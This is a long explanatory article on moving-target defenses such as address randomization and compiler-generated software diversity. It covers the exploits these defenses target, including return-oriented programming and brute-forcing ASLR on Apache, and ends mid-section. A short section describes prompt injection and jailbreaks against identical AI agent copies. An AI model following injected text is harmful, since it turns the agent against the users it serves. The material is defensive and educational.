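# Address randomization and software diversity as precedents for moving-target defense, from programs to AI agents

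## Why attacks on programs need a predictable target

A moving-target defense protects a computer system by changing some of its properties over time, or from one copy to the next, so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. The best-known example is address-space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads a program's code and data at randomly chosen places in memory. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight call it the most successful and widely deployed technique of its kind. The PaX project first built it for Linux in 2000, and the makers of Windows, Linux and Mac OS all adopted some form of it within the decade. Other defenses use software diversity, producing copies of a program that do the same work but differ in internal details that attacks rely on. More recently, researchers have begun to apply the same idea to systems built on large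 language models.

These defenses leave in place the programming error that lets an attacker in, so they can help only if the attacker also needs exact knowledge of the system's internals. A large class of attacks on programs requires that knowledge.

### Memory and the overwritten return address

When a program starts, the operating system gives it an address space, which is a long row of bytes numbered from zero upwards. The number of a byte is its address. Wagner, Weaver and colleagues (2021), in *Memory Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Berkeley, divide this space into four sections:

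- the code section, which holds the program's instructions;
- the static section, which holds constants and static variables;
- the heap, which holds data that the program requests space for while it runs;
- the stack, which holds the local variables of each function and the bookkeeping for function calls.

Most programs also load libraries, which are collections of functions that many programs share. The most important library here is libc, the C standard library.

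When one function calls another, the processor saves the address of the instruction at which the first function should resume. This return address is stored on the stack, in ordinary writable memory close to the second function's local variables. When the second function ends, the processor reads the return address and jumps to it. C does not check whether a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved.

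Suppose a function reserves 16 bytes, called a buffer, for a user's name at addresses 5000 to 5015, and the return address fills the next four bytes, 5016 to 5019. (These addresses are invented, and a real stack usually keeps other values between the buffer and the return address.) The programmer forgot to limit the length of the name, so a user who sends 20 bytes causes a buffer overflow: the first 16 bytes fill the buffer and the last four overwrite the return address. If those four bytes are arbitrary, the processor jumps to a meaningless place and the program most likely crashes. But an attacker who knows the layout can send machine instructions as the "name" and the number 5000 as the last four bytes. When the function ends, the processor jumps to 5000 and runs the attacker's instructions with the program's privileges.

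Security engineers call this code injection. It was in use by 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself over the Internet, infected over 6,000 computers, according to lecture slides from POSTECH (2026), a Korean university. *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* (Levy, 1996), written under the pen name Aleph One, became one of the most famous guides to the technique.

The attacker in the example needed to know the distance from the buffer to the return address (16 bytes) and the address of the buffer (5000). If either value had been wrong, the attack would have crashed the program instead of taking it over.

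### From injected code to borrowed code

Early countermeasures blocked injected instructions from running and left the memory layout unchanged. Memory comes in blocks called pages, and the operating system can mark each page as either writable or executable, but never both. Input from outside always lands in writable memory, so the processor will not run it. In the example, the jump to 5000 now ends in an error. A programmer known as Solar Designer wrote a Linux patch in 1997 that kept code from running on the stack, and Sun's Solaris 2.6 had a similar feature, according to slides from Stony Brook University (2023). Processor makers later added hardware support. Windows has had the protection since 2004, as Xiao notes in a lecture at ShanghaiTech University. *SoK*, a survey of software diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, judges that the protection ended most code injection with almost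 no loss of speed.

Attackers responded with code reuse attacks, which run instructions already in the program. Those instructions have to be executable, or the program could not work. In a return-to-libc attack, for example, the attacker uses a function in the libc library. Suppose the function at address 8400 starts another program. The attacker overflows the same buffer as before, but writes 8400 over the return address and places the name of the program to start where that function reads its input. The processor then runs a legitimate library function with input the attacker chose. The rule about pages does not stop the attack, because nothing the attacker sent has run as code.

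An attacker who can only call whole functions is limited to what the library's programmers provided. Hovav Shacham removed much of that limit with return-oriented programming, which chains together gadgets, short sequences of existing instructions that each end in a return. *Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the textbook for Berkeley's CS 161, gives a two-gadget example, restated here with invented addresses. It uses two registers, A and B, which are small stores inside the processor. At 8610, inside a library function, instructions copy a number from register A to register B and then return. At 9075, inside an unrelated function, instructions add 4 to register B and then return. The attacker writes 8610 and 9075 one after the other onto the stack. Each return takes the next number from the stack and jumps to it, so the processor runs both gadgets in order and ends up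 with A plus 4 in register B, a calculation that the programmer never wrote.

Longer chains of gadgets let an attacker do more. Evans and colleagues point out that a gadget can even begin in the middle of an instruction that the compiler intended as a whole. A large enough body of code contains enough gadgets for an attacker to build any computation. Assembling a chain is tedious because a gadget often changes other registers along the way, but software can do it automatically. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse*, by Snow, Monrose and colleagues, lists five processor families on which researchers have demonstrated the technique, including the x86 family found in most PCs. The Berkeley textbook concludes that non-executable pages are no longer much of an obstacle.

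Non-executable memory increased the number of addresses an attacker has to know. Code injection required the address of one buffer, while a gadget chain requires the address of every gadget in it and fails if any of them is wrong. This made memory layout a natural thing to randomize. If the operating system loads the library 3,000 bytes higher, the function from the example moves from 8400 to 11400, and a jump to 8400 lands in unrelated bytes.

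### Identical copies and the case for diversity

Attackers could usually find these addresses easily, because software makers ship the same program to everyone. Larsen and colleagues write that an attacker usually downloads a copy of the program that the victims run, searches it for flaws at leisure, and turns one of them into an exploit that works against every other copy. Mass production thus gives attackers economies of scale, as it does manufacturers. This is called the monoculture argument, by analogy with a field of genetically identical plants that one disease can wipe out.

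Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) made the argument in those biological terms in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. They noted that, as early as 1989, observers had remarked that only a few types of machine were vulnerable to the Morris worm. If attackers had to craft every intrusion for one particular machine, they reasoned, only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort, and their owners could pay for stronger protection. Diversity therefore promised protection mainly against mass attacks. It leaves the flaw in every copy, and an attacker may still find it worthwhile to study a single valuable target.

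Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that uniformity also has advantages: programs behave consistently, run on many machines, and are easier to debug, distribute and maintain. They therefore proposed varying only the details that nobody needs to be the same. A programming language fixes what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where a variable sits in memory. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, tend to settle those details the same way every time, and Forrest and colleagues wanted them settled at random instead.

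Forrest and colleagues tried randomizing the layout of the stack. They modified the compiler gcc so that any request for more than 16 bytes of stack space received between 8 and 64 extra bytes, in a randomly chosen multiple of 8. The padding changed the distance between the buffer and the return address, which stopped a known attack on lpr, the Linux printing program. In two test programs, the difference in processor time was negligible, and stack use rose by about 10 to 15 percent. The change was more a demonstration than a finished defense, because each request had only eight possible paddings, few enough for a patient attacker to try them all. They also saw that the address of the injected code remained predictable, because Linux kept a second copy of the attacker's input in a place that the padding did not affect.

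The idea is a little older. Frederick Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proposed "program evolution" in a paper that others usually date to 1993, though Cohen (2003), in the mailing-list post *Preventing exploitation with rebasing*, dated it to 1992. He wanted software to automatically generate equivalent programs, meaning ones that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, a set of University of Auckland lecture slides on the paper, lists his methods, which include reordering instructions, swapping them for others with the same effect, and inserting useless ones. Evans and colleagues nevertheless credit Forrest's group with the idea of generating variants to disrupt exploits, and Snow and colleagues trace ASLR to the padded stack.

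For years, it was impractical to give each customer a different version of a program. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) say this changed because the Internet can deliver an individual copy to each user and cloud computing supplies the processing power to make the copies.

### A service under a random key

Evans and colleagues offer a model that covers all these techniques. It is generous to the attacker: the service has at least one vulnerability, which the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Before starting the service S, the defender draws a random key k and uses it to transform S into a variant, S_k. The key fixes one particular layout. In the running example, k is the 3,000 bytes by which the library moved. Three statements then describe the defense:

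- For every legitimate input x, S_k(x) ≈ S(x), so that ordinary users notice no difference that matters.
- For an attack input a of the kind that the defense targets, S(a) is a compromise but S_k(a) is harmless.
- An attacker who learns enough about k can build an adjusted input a_k for which S_k(a_k) ≈ S(a), and the compromise is back.

In the example, a contains the number 8400 and a_k contains 11400. The vulnerability and the attacker's skill are the same in both cases.

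The defense therefore works only if the attack depends on something the key changes and the attacker has not learned enough of the key. If the attacker knows nothing about the key and must match it exactly, each attempt has a 1/2^n chance of success, where n is the key's entropy, or number of random bits. With 16 bits, that is one in 65,536.

A failed attack of this kind may still do harm, because it often crashes the program. Evans and colleagues count a crash as a success for the defense, since it exposes no confidential data, but the operator of a service that has to stay available may disagree.

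They sort the ways around such a defense into five strategies:

- A circumvention attack depends on nothing that the key changes, so the attacker can ignore the randomization.
- In a deputy attack, the attacker gets the program itself, which contains the code for the transformation, to apply it to the attacker's data.
- Brute force and entropy reduction attacks try one key after another, or use an input that works under many keys at once so that fewer tries are enough.
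- A probing attack first sends inputs, called probes, whose only purpose is to reveal something about the key, and then builds the exploit from the answers.
- An incremental attack is a longer form of probing that recovers the key piece by piece, for example one byte at a time.

Researchers disagree about how much protection is left. Larsen and colleagues hold that removing predictability is in most cases as effective as restricting what an attacker can do with it. Evans and colleagues argue that the benefit of a moving target is often much smaller than one would expect. The claims conflict less than they seem to, because Larsen and colleagues are describing attackers who arrive with an exploit made for another copy of the program, while Evans and colleagues are describing attackers who study the copy in front of them.

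### AI agents as identical copies

An AI agent is a language model that acts on behalf of a user or company through tools such as a mailbox, a web browser or a company database. Its developer usually steers it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before anything the user writes. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Both attacks can exploit regularities in how a particular model responds to certain wording, and neither needs a memory address. All copies of an agent normally run the same model under the same system prompt, so an attacker can open an account, try wordings until one works, and use it against every other customer's copy. Models usually choose their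 words partly at random, so the attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, but its odds of success are about the same for every copy.

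## Choosing what to randomize: addresses, code layout, instructions and data

A designer can randomize the addresses at which a program's large memory regions begin, the arrangement of the code inside those regions, or the way the program encodes its instructions and data. Each choice disrupts only some attacks, slows the program to some degree, and complicates routine work such as fixing bugs and distributing updates.

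### Shifting whole regions of memory

ASLR changes only starting addresses. The design document of the PaX project divides a program's memory into three areas and shifts each by its own random amount whenever the program starts. On 32-bit PCs, the shifts have the following entropy:

- 16 bits for the program's own code and static data, together with the heap that follows them;
- 16 bits for the library area, which also holds other blocks of memory that the program requests while it runs;
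- 24 bits for the stack.

PaX randomizes 16 bits of a library's address and 24 bits of the stack's because the two have different alignment requirements. A library has to begin at the start of a 4,096-byte page, so the last 12 of the 32 bits in its address cannot vary, and PaX randomizes the 16 bits above those. The stack can begin at any multiple of 16, which leaves room for eight more random bits. PaX shifts the three memory areas independently, so an attack that needs addresses from two of them has to guess both shifts at once.

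Everything inside an area shifts by the same amount, so two library functions that are 50 bytes apart before the shift are still 50 bytes apart after it. PaX could have moved each library separately, but a commenter on LWN, a Linux news site, gave two reasons for moving them together. Many separate shifts break the free address space into small pieces, which may leave no room for a large block of data. An attacker also usually needs the address of only one library.

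The term ASLR dates from July 2001, according to isopenbsdsecu.re's *ASLR*, and OpenBSD added a random stack offset a month later. The standard Linux kernel has included partial randomization since 2005. Evans and colleagues write that Microsoft introduced ASLR in Windows Vista in 2007, followed by Windows Server 2008 and Windows 7, and that Apple introduced a limited form in Mac OS X 10.5.

Van de Ven (2005), in *Patch 0/6 virtual address space randomisation*, presented a first set of changes to the standard Linux kernel that randomized only part of the address space. According to LWN's *Address space randomization in 2.6*, the patches moved the stack within a range of 64 kilobytes and the library area within one megabyte, and critics complained that an attacker could soon find the right address by trying repeatedly. Van de Ven replied that he wanted to get the mechanism tested first and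 could widen the ranges later.

Large databases were one obstacle to wider ranges. Van de Ven pointed out that Oracle, DB2 and similar programs tend to map two gigabytes or more in a single piece, and two gigabytes is half of what a 32-bit program can address. In an exchange that Moser (2005) continued, the kernel developer Rik van Riel added that breaking such programs was unacceptable for Linux distributions. According to a later post on the Linux kernel mailing list, Oracle and Linux creator Linus Torvalds's mail program both failed when the shifts ranged over 256 megabytes. The shifts were therefore limited to eight megabytes for the stack and one for the libraries.

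The library area was randomized over one megabyte, or 256 pages, which gave only 8 bits of entropy. On 64-bit PCs, which have far more address space, the range was one terabyte and the entropy 28 bits, according to a proposal on LKML. Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, concluded that randomization could not stop local or targeted attackers, and that its main use was to "degrade the economy of automated remote attacks", as quoted by LWN. In 1997, Forrest and colleagues had expected the same of diversity.

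### Programs that can run at any address

Libraries were easy to move because different programs had always loaded them at different addresses. The main program was harder to move because compilers traditionally assumed it would start at one fixed address and wrote addresses based on that assumption into its instructions. If the operating system moved such a program, those instructions would refer to the wrong places.

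A position-independent executable avoids this problem. Its instructions find the program's own code and data by their distance from the current instruction, so the program works wherever the operating system loads it. If a developer does not compile a program this way, ASLR still moves the stack and the libraries but leaves the program itself in place, according to a message on a Gentoo mailing list.

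Position independence slows a program down. The survey by Larsen and colleagues gives the slowdown from ASLR as 9 percent on 32-bit PCs and 2 percent on 64-bit PCs, from measurements by Mathias Payer. The 32-bit processors have few registers and no convenient way to address data relative to the current instruction, so the compiler has to add instructions and often give up a register. According to Evans and colleagues, Ubuntu compiled only the programs it considered critical to security as position-independent executables, because of the slowdown and because it was unsure that every program would still work. The other programs kept their code at a predictable address.

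### Rearranging the code inside a program

Shifting each memory area by a single random offset adds little overhead, but an attacker who learns one address can then locate everything in that area. Fine-grained randomization also changes the distances between items within an area. It usually relies on a compiler, because a compiler can generate the same program in many ways.

An ordinary compiler improves a piece of code in three steps, as Larsen and colleagues describe: it checks whether a change is possible, estimates whether the change would make the program faster, and applies it if so. A diversifying compiler replaces the estimate, wholly or in part, with a random choice. It can make the changes that Cohen proposed, such as swapping instructions for equivalents (a negation and a subtraction in place of an addition, for instance) or inserting useless ones. The simplest useless ones are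 no-operation instructions, which do nothing except take up space. Other changes include the following:

- keeping a value in a different register;
- reordering the functions, or the blocks of instructions inside a function, and adding jumps so that the blocks still run in the right order;
- reordering the variables on the stack or reversing the direction in which it grows.

Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, built such a compiler and measured its effect on gadgets. In one setting, it inserted a no-operation instruction before each ordinary instruction with a probability of one half, choosing at random among five kinds that were one or two bytes long. This moved all the code that followed by a different amount in every copy.

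The insertions also destroyed unintended gadgets. In one example, two neighboring instructions consist of the bytes 89 11 and 01 C3. The first stores a number in memory and the second adds two registers. If an attacker makes the processor start at the second byte, it reads 11 01 as a different addition and C3 as a return, which together form a usable gadget. Inserting a no-operation instruction between the two original instructions separates 11 from 01, which removes the gadget without changing what the program computes.

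Homescu and colleagues counted a gadget as surviving if it still did the same thing at the same position in the file. Reordering instructions left fewer than 5 percent of gadgets on average, and inserting a no-operation instruction before every instruction left fewer than 4 percent. Inserting them half the time worked almost as well and slowed a standard set of test programs by 5 percent on average, although a speech-recognition program ran 23 percent slower. Files grew by 4 to 23 percent.

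They preferred this count to entropy alone because a compiler can insert any number of no-operation instructions without necessarily stopping an attack. Suppose it inserts ten of them directly before a gadget, starting at the gadget's old address. An attacker who jumps to that address runs the ten harmless instructions and then the gadget, so the old attack still works despite the changed layout.

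The shifts are also less random than the number of insertions suggests. After 1,000 instructions at the half-time setting, the average shift is 900 bytes, and nearly every copy's shift is within 100 bytes of that. The spread grows with distance into the program, so early gadgets are easier to find than late ones. Homescu and colleagues argue that an attacker has to locate each gadget separately. This holds best for gadgets that are far apart, because neighboring gadgets have almost the same amount of padding before them and so shift by almost the same distance.

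### Randomizing before or after release

When a program is randomized determines who does the randomizing. The survey by Larsen and colleagues follows a program through compilation, linking (which joins separately compiled parts), installation, loading and running. The table gives examples from each stage. Most of the figures come from the schemes' own developers, who used different tests, so they show only rough magnitudes.

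| Stage | Who does the work | Example and reported slowdown | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Software maker | Inserting no-operation instructions: 5% on average | Requires source code and a separate file for each user |
| Linking | Software maker | Reordering functions and variables: 0% to 4% | Requires the compiled parts and a separate file for each user |
| Installation | User's computer | Moving each instruction to a random address: 13% to 16% | Has to reconstruct the program from machine code; invalidates digital signatures |
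| Loading | User's computer | ASLR: 2% or 9%; shuffling small pieces of code: 1% to 5% | Finer schemes prevent programs from sharing memory |
| Running | User's computer | Placing heap data at random: 5% in Firefox, 20% in a standard test | Covers only what the program creates while it runs |

Larsen and colleagues found slowdowns of about 1 to 11 percent for schemes that act before the maker distributes the program, and 1 to 250 percent for those that act afterwards. They cite an estimate that a defense must slow programs by less than 5 to 10 percent to be widely used.

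Much of the extra overhead of randomizing a program after release comes from working without source code. A tool on the user's computer has only the program's bytes, and compilers place data between the instructions. No method can tell the two apart correctly in every program, so a careful tool adds checks that catch its mistakes while the program runs, which slows the program down. One scheme replaces code only where it can identify the code reliably, and only with other code of exactly the same length. This is safe and fast, but attackers can still use any code the tool overlooks, and whole functions keep their addresses, so return-to-libc attacks still work. Larsen and colleagues warn that the two fastest tools they examined might change what a program does.

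Late randomization, done on the user's computer, lets the maker sell one identical file to all its customers without paying to produce variants. It also works for old programs whose source code is lost. If the layout changes only in memory, studying the file on disk gives an attacker no clues to another user's layout. However, users or malicious software can switch the randomization off, and every computer needs a copy of the tool that performs it, which gives attackers another widely installed program to break into.

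### A different copy for every download

In *E unibus pluram* (2010), Franz argued that programs should be randomized before release so that every person who downloads one receives a unique version. An app store would run the diversifying compiler, so neither developers nor users would notice any difference. Each copy would get its own random seed, a number from which the compiler derives all its random choices. The seed is a key because anyone who has it, along with the source code and the compiler, can reproduce the copy exactly.

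Franz estimated the cost of compiling unique copies of the Firefox browser, which then had about 30 million lines of code. Compiling it took about half an hour on a server like those Amazon rented out, which came to 9 cents per copy. Homescu and colleagues later calculated that a million copies would cost between $7,020 and $13,520 at Amazon's April 2013 prices, or about one cent each. They saved 60 percent of the compiling time by doing the steps common to every copy just once. Users downloaded Firefox 4 more than 7 million times within a day of its release, so a unique copy for each download would have cost about $49,000 at the lowest of these rates.

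Homescu and colleagues wrote that their system was already building and distributing diversified copies of Firefox. Schemes in everyday software have tended to randomize the code on the user's machine instead. OpenBSD ships the compiled parts of its kernel and relinks them in a random order on each computer, so each boot uses a new layout. The Tor Browser's developers tried a scheme called selfrando in test releases for Linux, which shuffled the browser's functions each time it loaded. Both projects shipped the necessary information about the program's parts with the program, so neither had to reconstruct code from raw bytes.

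### Hiding what a security update repairs

Unique copies can also hinder attackers who study security updates, a use Franz considered equally important. These attackers compare the program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixes, and can then attack everyone who has not yet installed the update. Microsoft releases its updates on a Tuesday, and security specialists call the next day Exploit Wednesday.

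Coppens, De Sutter and De Bosschere, in *Protecting your software updates*, tested whether diversity interferes with this method. They ran the comparison tools that attackers commonly use on three real security fixes and one change of algorithm. With ordinary copies, the best tool ruled out more than 99.98 percent of the irrelevant instructions in three of the four cases. They then compiled the old and new versions with different random choices, so that the two files differed almost everywhere. The tools could still find the change, but they ruled out only about 90 percent of the program, which left an attacker roughly 100 times as much code to inspect.

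Diversifying the programs made them 20 to 39 percent slower, even at the milder of two settings. The update files, which normally contain only the differences between versions, were typically 28 to 47 times as large. The update file for a fix that changed only four numbers in the program grew about 1,690-fold. That fix most needed hiding, because without diversity its update file pointed attackers directly to the four numbers. Coppens and colleagues concluded that the method was effective but not necessarily efficient, and that a software maker might reserve it for critical flaws that attackers do not yet know about. They also expected attackers to convert both versions to a standard form before comparing them, though probably not completely.

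ASLR offers no such protection, because the file on disk is the same for everyone and the shift happens only in memory.

### Complications for developers and users

Developers rely on copies of a program being identical, perhaps more than they realize. One LWN reader objected in 2005 that randomization makes it harder to reproduce a crash by running a program again with the same input. Another answered that developers could turn randomization off on their own machines. That helps while they are writing the program, but not when it crashes on a customer's computer.

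Crash reports from customers contain the address of the instruction at which the program failed. The maker's server looks up the line of source code for that address and groups matching reports to see which faults are most common. If every copy has a different layout, the same fault produces different addresses. Larsen and colleagues suggest translating each report into the form that an unmodified copy would have sent, which the maker can do by using the seed to rebuild the customer's copy. But the report, or whatever identifies the copy, must then be kept confidential in transit, because an attacker who intercepts the seed knows the complete layout.

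Updates need similar treatment because an update that lists only the differences from the old version fits just one copy. In Franz's design, the customer's computer sends its seed and version number to the server, which compiles the old and new versions with that seed and sends back the differences.

Unique copies also make tampering harder to detect. Users can normally compute a file's checksum, a short number derived from its contents, and compare it with the one the maker published, but unique copies have no single correct checksum. Franz mentioned video services that want proof that a customer's player is unmodified, and saw no ready solution for them. An operating system may also refuse to start a digitally signed program if its file has changed since the maker signed it, which rules out tools that rewrite the file during installation. Randomizing the program in memory leaves the signed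 file unchanged.

Shuffling the code inside a shared library can also increase memory use. Nearly every program on a Linux computer uses the library libc, and the operating system normally keeps one copy of libc's code in memory for all of them. Plain ASLR still allows this sharing, because position-independent code has the same bytes at any address. If the code is shuffled differently for each program, each needs its own copy.

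### Scrambling instructions and data

Instruction-set randomization leaves a program's code in place and changes how it is encoded. In RISE, a version described by Evans and colleagues, the system combines each byte of the program with a random key byte during loading. It uses exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR twice with the same key restores the original: 1011 combined with the key 0110 gives 1101, and 1101 combined with 0110 gives 1011 again. The system applies the key a second time just before an instruction runs, which recovers the instruction. Instructions that an attacker injects were never encoded, so applying the key turns them into nonsense.

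Ordinary processors cannot do this decoding, so most versions imitate a processor in software. Larsen and colleagues list a slowdown of 62 percent for a web server under RISE. An earlier version slowed a file-transfer program by 33 percent and the mail program sendmail by 1,974 percent, to about 21 times its normal running time. Non-executable memory stops the same injected instructions with almost no slowdown.

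Data randomization applies the same operation to the data a program stores. PointGuard, an early example, keeps every pointer (a stored memory address) in XOR-encoded form and decodes it when the program needs it. If an attacker overwrites a pointer with the plain number 8400, the program decodes it to some other address. Cristian Cadar and colleagues extended the idea to data in general. They analyze the program to find which data each instruction may use, then give each group of data its own key. A write that runs past the end of one piece of data and into a different group is therefore encoded with the wrong key. A similar scheme slowed common Linux utilities by 15 percent.

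### Attacks that avoid the randomized property

Attackers can use anything that a defense leaves in place to get around it. Evans and colleagues report that ASLR in Mac OS X Snow Leopard moved libraries but not the stack, the heap or the program's own code. Windows 7 moved its own components completely, but moved an application only if its developer had set an option that was off by default. Gadgets in code that doesn't move are as easy to use as they were before ASLR, and a real attack on Adobe Reader used return-oriented programming to get past ASLR in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Fine-grained schemes can have the same weakness. When Homescu and colleagues compared 30 diversified copies of each test program, they often found the same gadgets at the beginning and end of the files, and traced them to the C runtime library's setup code.

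Other attacks use distances that stay fixed. In a partial overwrite, the attacker replaces only the last part of an address already in memory. Suppose that shifts are always multiples of 1,000, just as real shifts are multiples of 4,096. The return address on the stack is 8450, inside the library from the running example, and the attacker wants to reach a function at 8400. If the library moves by 3,000, the return address becomes 11450 and the function moves to 11400. Either way, the attacker only has to change the last two digits from 50 to 00. The random part of the address is already correct, because the program put it there. PCs store the last byte of an address first, so an overflow reaches that byte before the others. Fine-grained randomization prevents this attack if it changes the distance between the two addresses.

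Some attacks change data without ever redirecting the program. For example, a record might hold a 16-byte user name followed by a single byte that is 1 for administrators and 0 for everyone else. A user who sends a 17-byte name can set that byte to 1, and the program then grants the extra rights. The attacker needs to know that the byte comes directly after the name, but not where the record is in memory. Neither ASLR nor instruction-set randomization stops this attack, because it uses no absolute address and injects no instructions. Reordering the fields would help, but Evans and colleagues caution that a tool cannot do this safely without analyzing the program in depth, because some code may depend on the original order.

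Randomizing a web server's memory addresses or instruction encoding does not stop SQL injection, which takes place at a higher level. Many websites build commands in the database language SQL from text that visitors type in. If a site does not check that text, a visitor can include SQL commands in it, and the database carries them out. Randomizing the SQL language itself can stop the attack. The site's developers attach a secret random number to every SQL keyword in the site's own commands, and a filter in front of the database rejects keywords that lack the number. An injected command fails because the visitor does not know the number.

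Deputy attacks exploit the many defenses that encode or relocate parts of a program while it runs, because the program must then contain both the key and the code that applies it. Under PointGuard, for instance, the program contains instructions that encode each new pointer. An attacker who can feed those instructions a chosen address gets back a correctly encoded pointer without learning the key.

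Attackers can also exploit the table through which a program calls library functions. Each time the program starts, the operating system arranges for the table to lead to the library's new location. If the table stays at a known address, an attacker can jump to one of its entries and reach the corresponding function, wherever the library is. This works only for functions that the program already uses. Homescu and colleagues' compiler left this table unchanged, although they noted that it could displace the entries by adding dummy functions.

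### A test for a candidate property

In the model of Evans and colleagues, a randomized service must treat legitimate inputs as before and attack inputs differently. A property is therefore suitable for randomization only if the attacks in question depend on it and legitimate use does not.

The second condition is easiest to meet at a low level. C does not guarantee that data will be at any particular address, so well-written programs do not rely on one, and a compiler or operating system can vary addresses automatically. The condition can still fail when a program depends on something the language rules do not cover. Oracle did not need any particular address, but it needed a very large unbroken block of them, which limited how far Linux could move things. At higher levels, such as the behavior of a whole application, there are usually no written rules about what users depend on. Evans and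 colleagues point out that developers then have to make the variants by hand, and that how much security the variants provide is much harder to reason about.

The first condition has to hold for each kind of attack separately. Randomizing the choice of registers can break a gadget chain, but it does not stop a return-to-libc attack, which does not depend on which registers the library function uses internally. Randomizing instruction encodings met the condition when most attackers injected code, but it became much less useful once they switched to reusing code already in memory.

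Attackers and legitimate users sometimes rely on the same property, as when both return-to-libc attacks and ordinary programs use the standard names and entry points of library functions. Larsen and colleagues describe a scheme that copies each function to a secret entry point and turns the original into a trap that stops the program. Legitimate programs must then be given the secret entry points, or they will trigger the trap too. The defense can still work, but every program that uses the library now contains the secret entry points, and a deputy attack can use them there.

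## Counting the guesses an attacker needs

An attacker who does not know a program's memory layout can try to guess it. Whether guessing is practical depends mainly on how many guesses the attack takes on average and how quickly the attacker can make them.

### An attack on the Apache web server

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux PC with PaX's ASLR and non-executable memory. The then-current version of Apache had no known buffer overflow, so they added one by using a 64-byte buffer with no length check, modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module for Apache.

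Shacham and colleagues used a return-to-libc attack because injected instructions would not have run. Such an attack usually needs the address of a library function and the address of the attacker's text on the stack, which the function reads as its input. Under PaX, guessing both at once would mean guessing 16 + 24 = 40 bits. But a little further along the stack, at a distance that PaX does not change, Apache had already stored the address of the buffer holding this text. The attack made the library function take its input from that stored address, so only the library's 16 bits were left to guess.

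Each probe replaced the return address with a guess at the address of a library function that pauses the program, with the pause set to about 16 seconds. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, which closed the connection immediately, while the right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The attackers could then work out every other address in the library, including that of a function that runs any command. They used a second overflow to call that function.

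The way Apache handles connections kept the crashes from delaying the attack. A parent process forks, creating child processes that serve visitors and are copies of itself, with the same memory layout. When a child crashed, the parent forked another with the same layout, so every wrong guess ruled out one possibility for good.

Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. Each probe produced about 200 bytes of network traffic, so an average attack produced 6.4 megabytes. Shacham and colleagues concluded that the only benefit of PaX-style ASLR on 32-bit computers was to slow the spread of worms a little.

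### From random bits to probes

If a layout with n bits of entropy stays fixed, the attacker can try each of the 2^n possibilities once, in turn, and the right one is equally likely to come at any position in the sequence.

With two bits, for example, there are four layouts. The first probe succeeds with probability 1/4. The second succeeds if the first one fails (3/4) and the attacker then picks the right layout from the remaining three (1/3), and 3/4 × 1/3 is again 1/4. The same holds for the third and fourth probes, so the average number of probes is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. In general:

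expected probes = (1 + 2 + … + 2^n) / 2^n = (2^n + 1) / 2 ≈ 2^(n−1)

For 16 bits, this is about 32,768 probes, and each additional bit doubles the number. (Changing the layout after every probe also doubles it, but does no more than that.)

An average of 32,768 probes in 216 seconds is about 150 probes per second. The table shows how long an average attack would take at that rate and at nine probes per minute.

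| Entropy | Average probes | At 150 per second | At 9 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 2,048 | 14 seconds | 4 hours |
| 16 bits | 32,768 | 4 minutes | 2.5 days |
| 20 bits | 524,288 | 1 hour | 40 days |
| 28 bits | 134 million | 10 days | 28 years |
| 40 bits | 550 billion | 116 years | 116,000 years |

These times are approximate. Trying all 65,536 layouts at a steady 150 probes per second takes about 437 seconds, so the trial that lasted 810 seconds must have run much more slowly.

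Shacham and colleagues saw little room for improvement on 32-bit computers. Page alignment leaves an operating system at most 20 bits of a library's address to randomize, and an attacker can search all of those possibilities in about an hour. Shuffling the functions inside the library as it loads does not help against this attack, because the attacker needs only one function and can search for it directly. A compiler can also vary the part of a function's address that page alignment fixes, which Shacham and colleagues estimated could add 10 to 12 bits.

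They expected 64-bit computers to solve the problem. They wrote that these machines would probably have at least 40 bits available for randomization, and that an attacker trying to guess 40 bits would be noticed.

### Whether crash detection can stop the guessing

Nearly every wrong guess crashes a process, so an attack like the one on Apache causes thousands of crashes within minutes. PaX's developers therefore suggested combining ASLR with a program that detects crashes and responds to them. Shacham and colleagues agreed that such a program could detect the attack, but argued that it had no good way to respond.

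If the watcher alerts an administrator, the attack will probably be over before the administrator understands the problem. If it shuts the server down, anyone who can crash the server can also take it offline. Reports from 2000 put Amazon's losses from downtime at about $180,000 per hour. A shutdown may still be better than a takeover, but it is hard to tell in time whether a flaw allows a takeover or only a crash. In June 2002, Apache's developers announced that a flaw could only crash 32-bit servers, and had to correct themselves days later when someone published a working attack.

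The watcher could also block the computers that send the probes, but attackers already controlled networks of hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers, so no computer had to connect more than once. Large sites also spread their visitors over many servers, and a watcher on one server does not detect crashes on the others.

Finally, the watcher could tolerate a limited number of crashes. If it acts only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can send nine probes a minute without triggering it. An attack on 16 bits then takes about two and a half days on average, as the table shows.

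This last option looks much better with more entropy. At 28 bits, an attacker making nine probes per minute would need an average of 28 years. Even a generous limit of ten crashes per second would delay the attacker by about five months, which gives an administrator time to find and repair the flaw. If the limit counts all crashes of a service, using a network of hijacked computers doesn't speed up the guessing. An attacker can still cause downtime by deliberately exceeding the limit so that the watcher suspends the service. A crash limit is therefore reasonable for a 64-bit server whose operator prefers an interruption to a break-in, provided that the attacker has to guess all 28 bits.

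### Making one guess cover many layouts

The formula applies when each guess is right for exactly one layout, but Evans and colleagues describe attacks in which one guess works for many. If a guess works for w of the 2^n layouts, the effective randomness is n − log2(w) bits.

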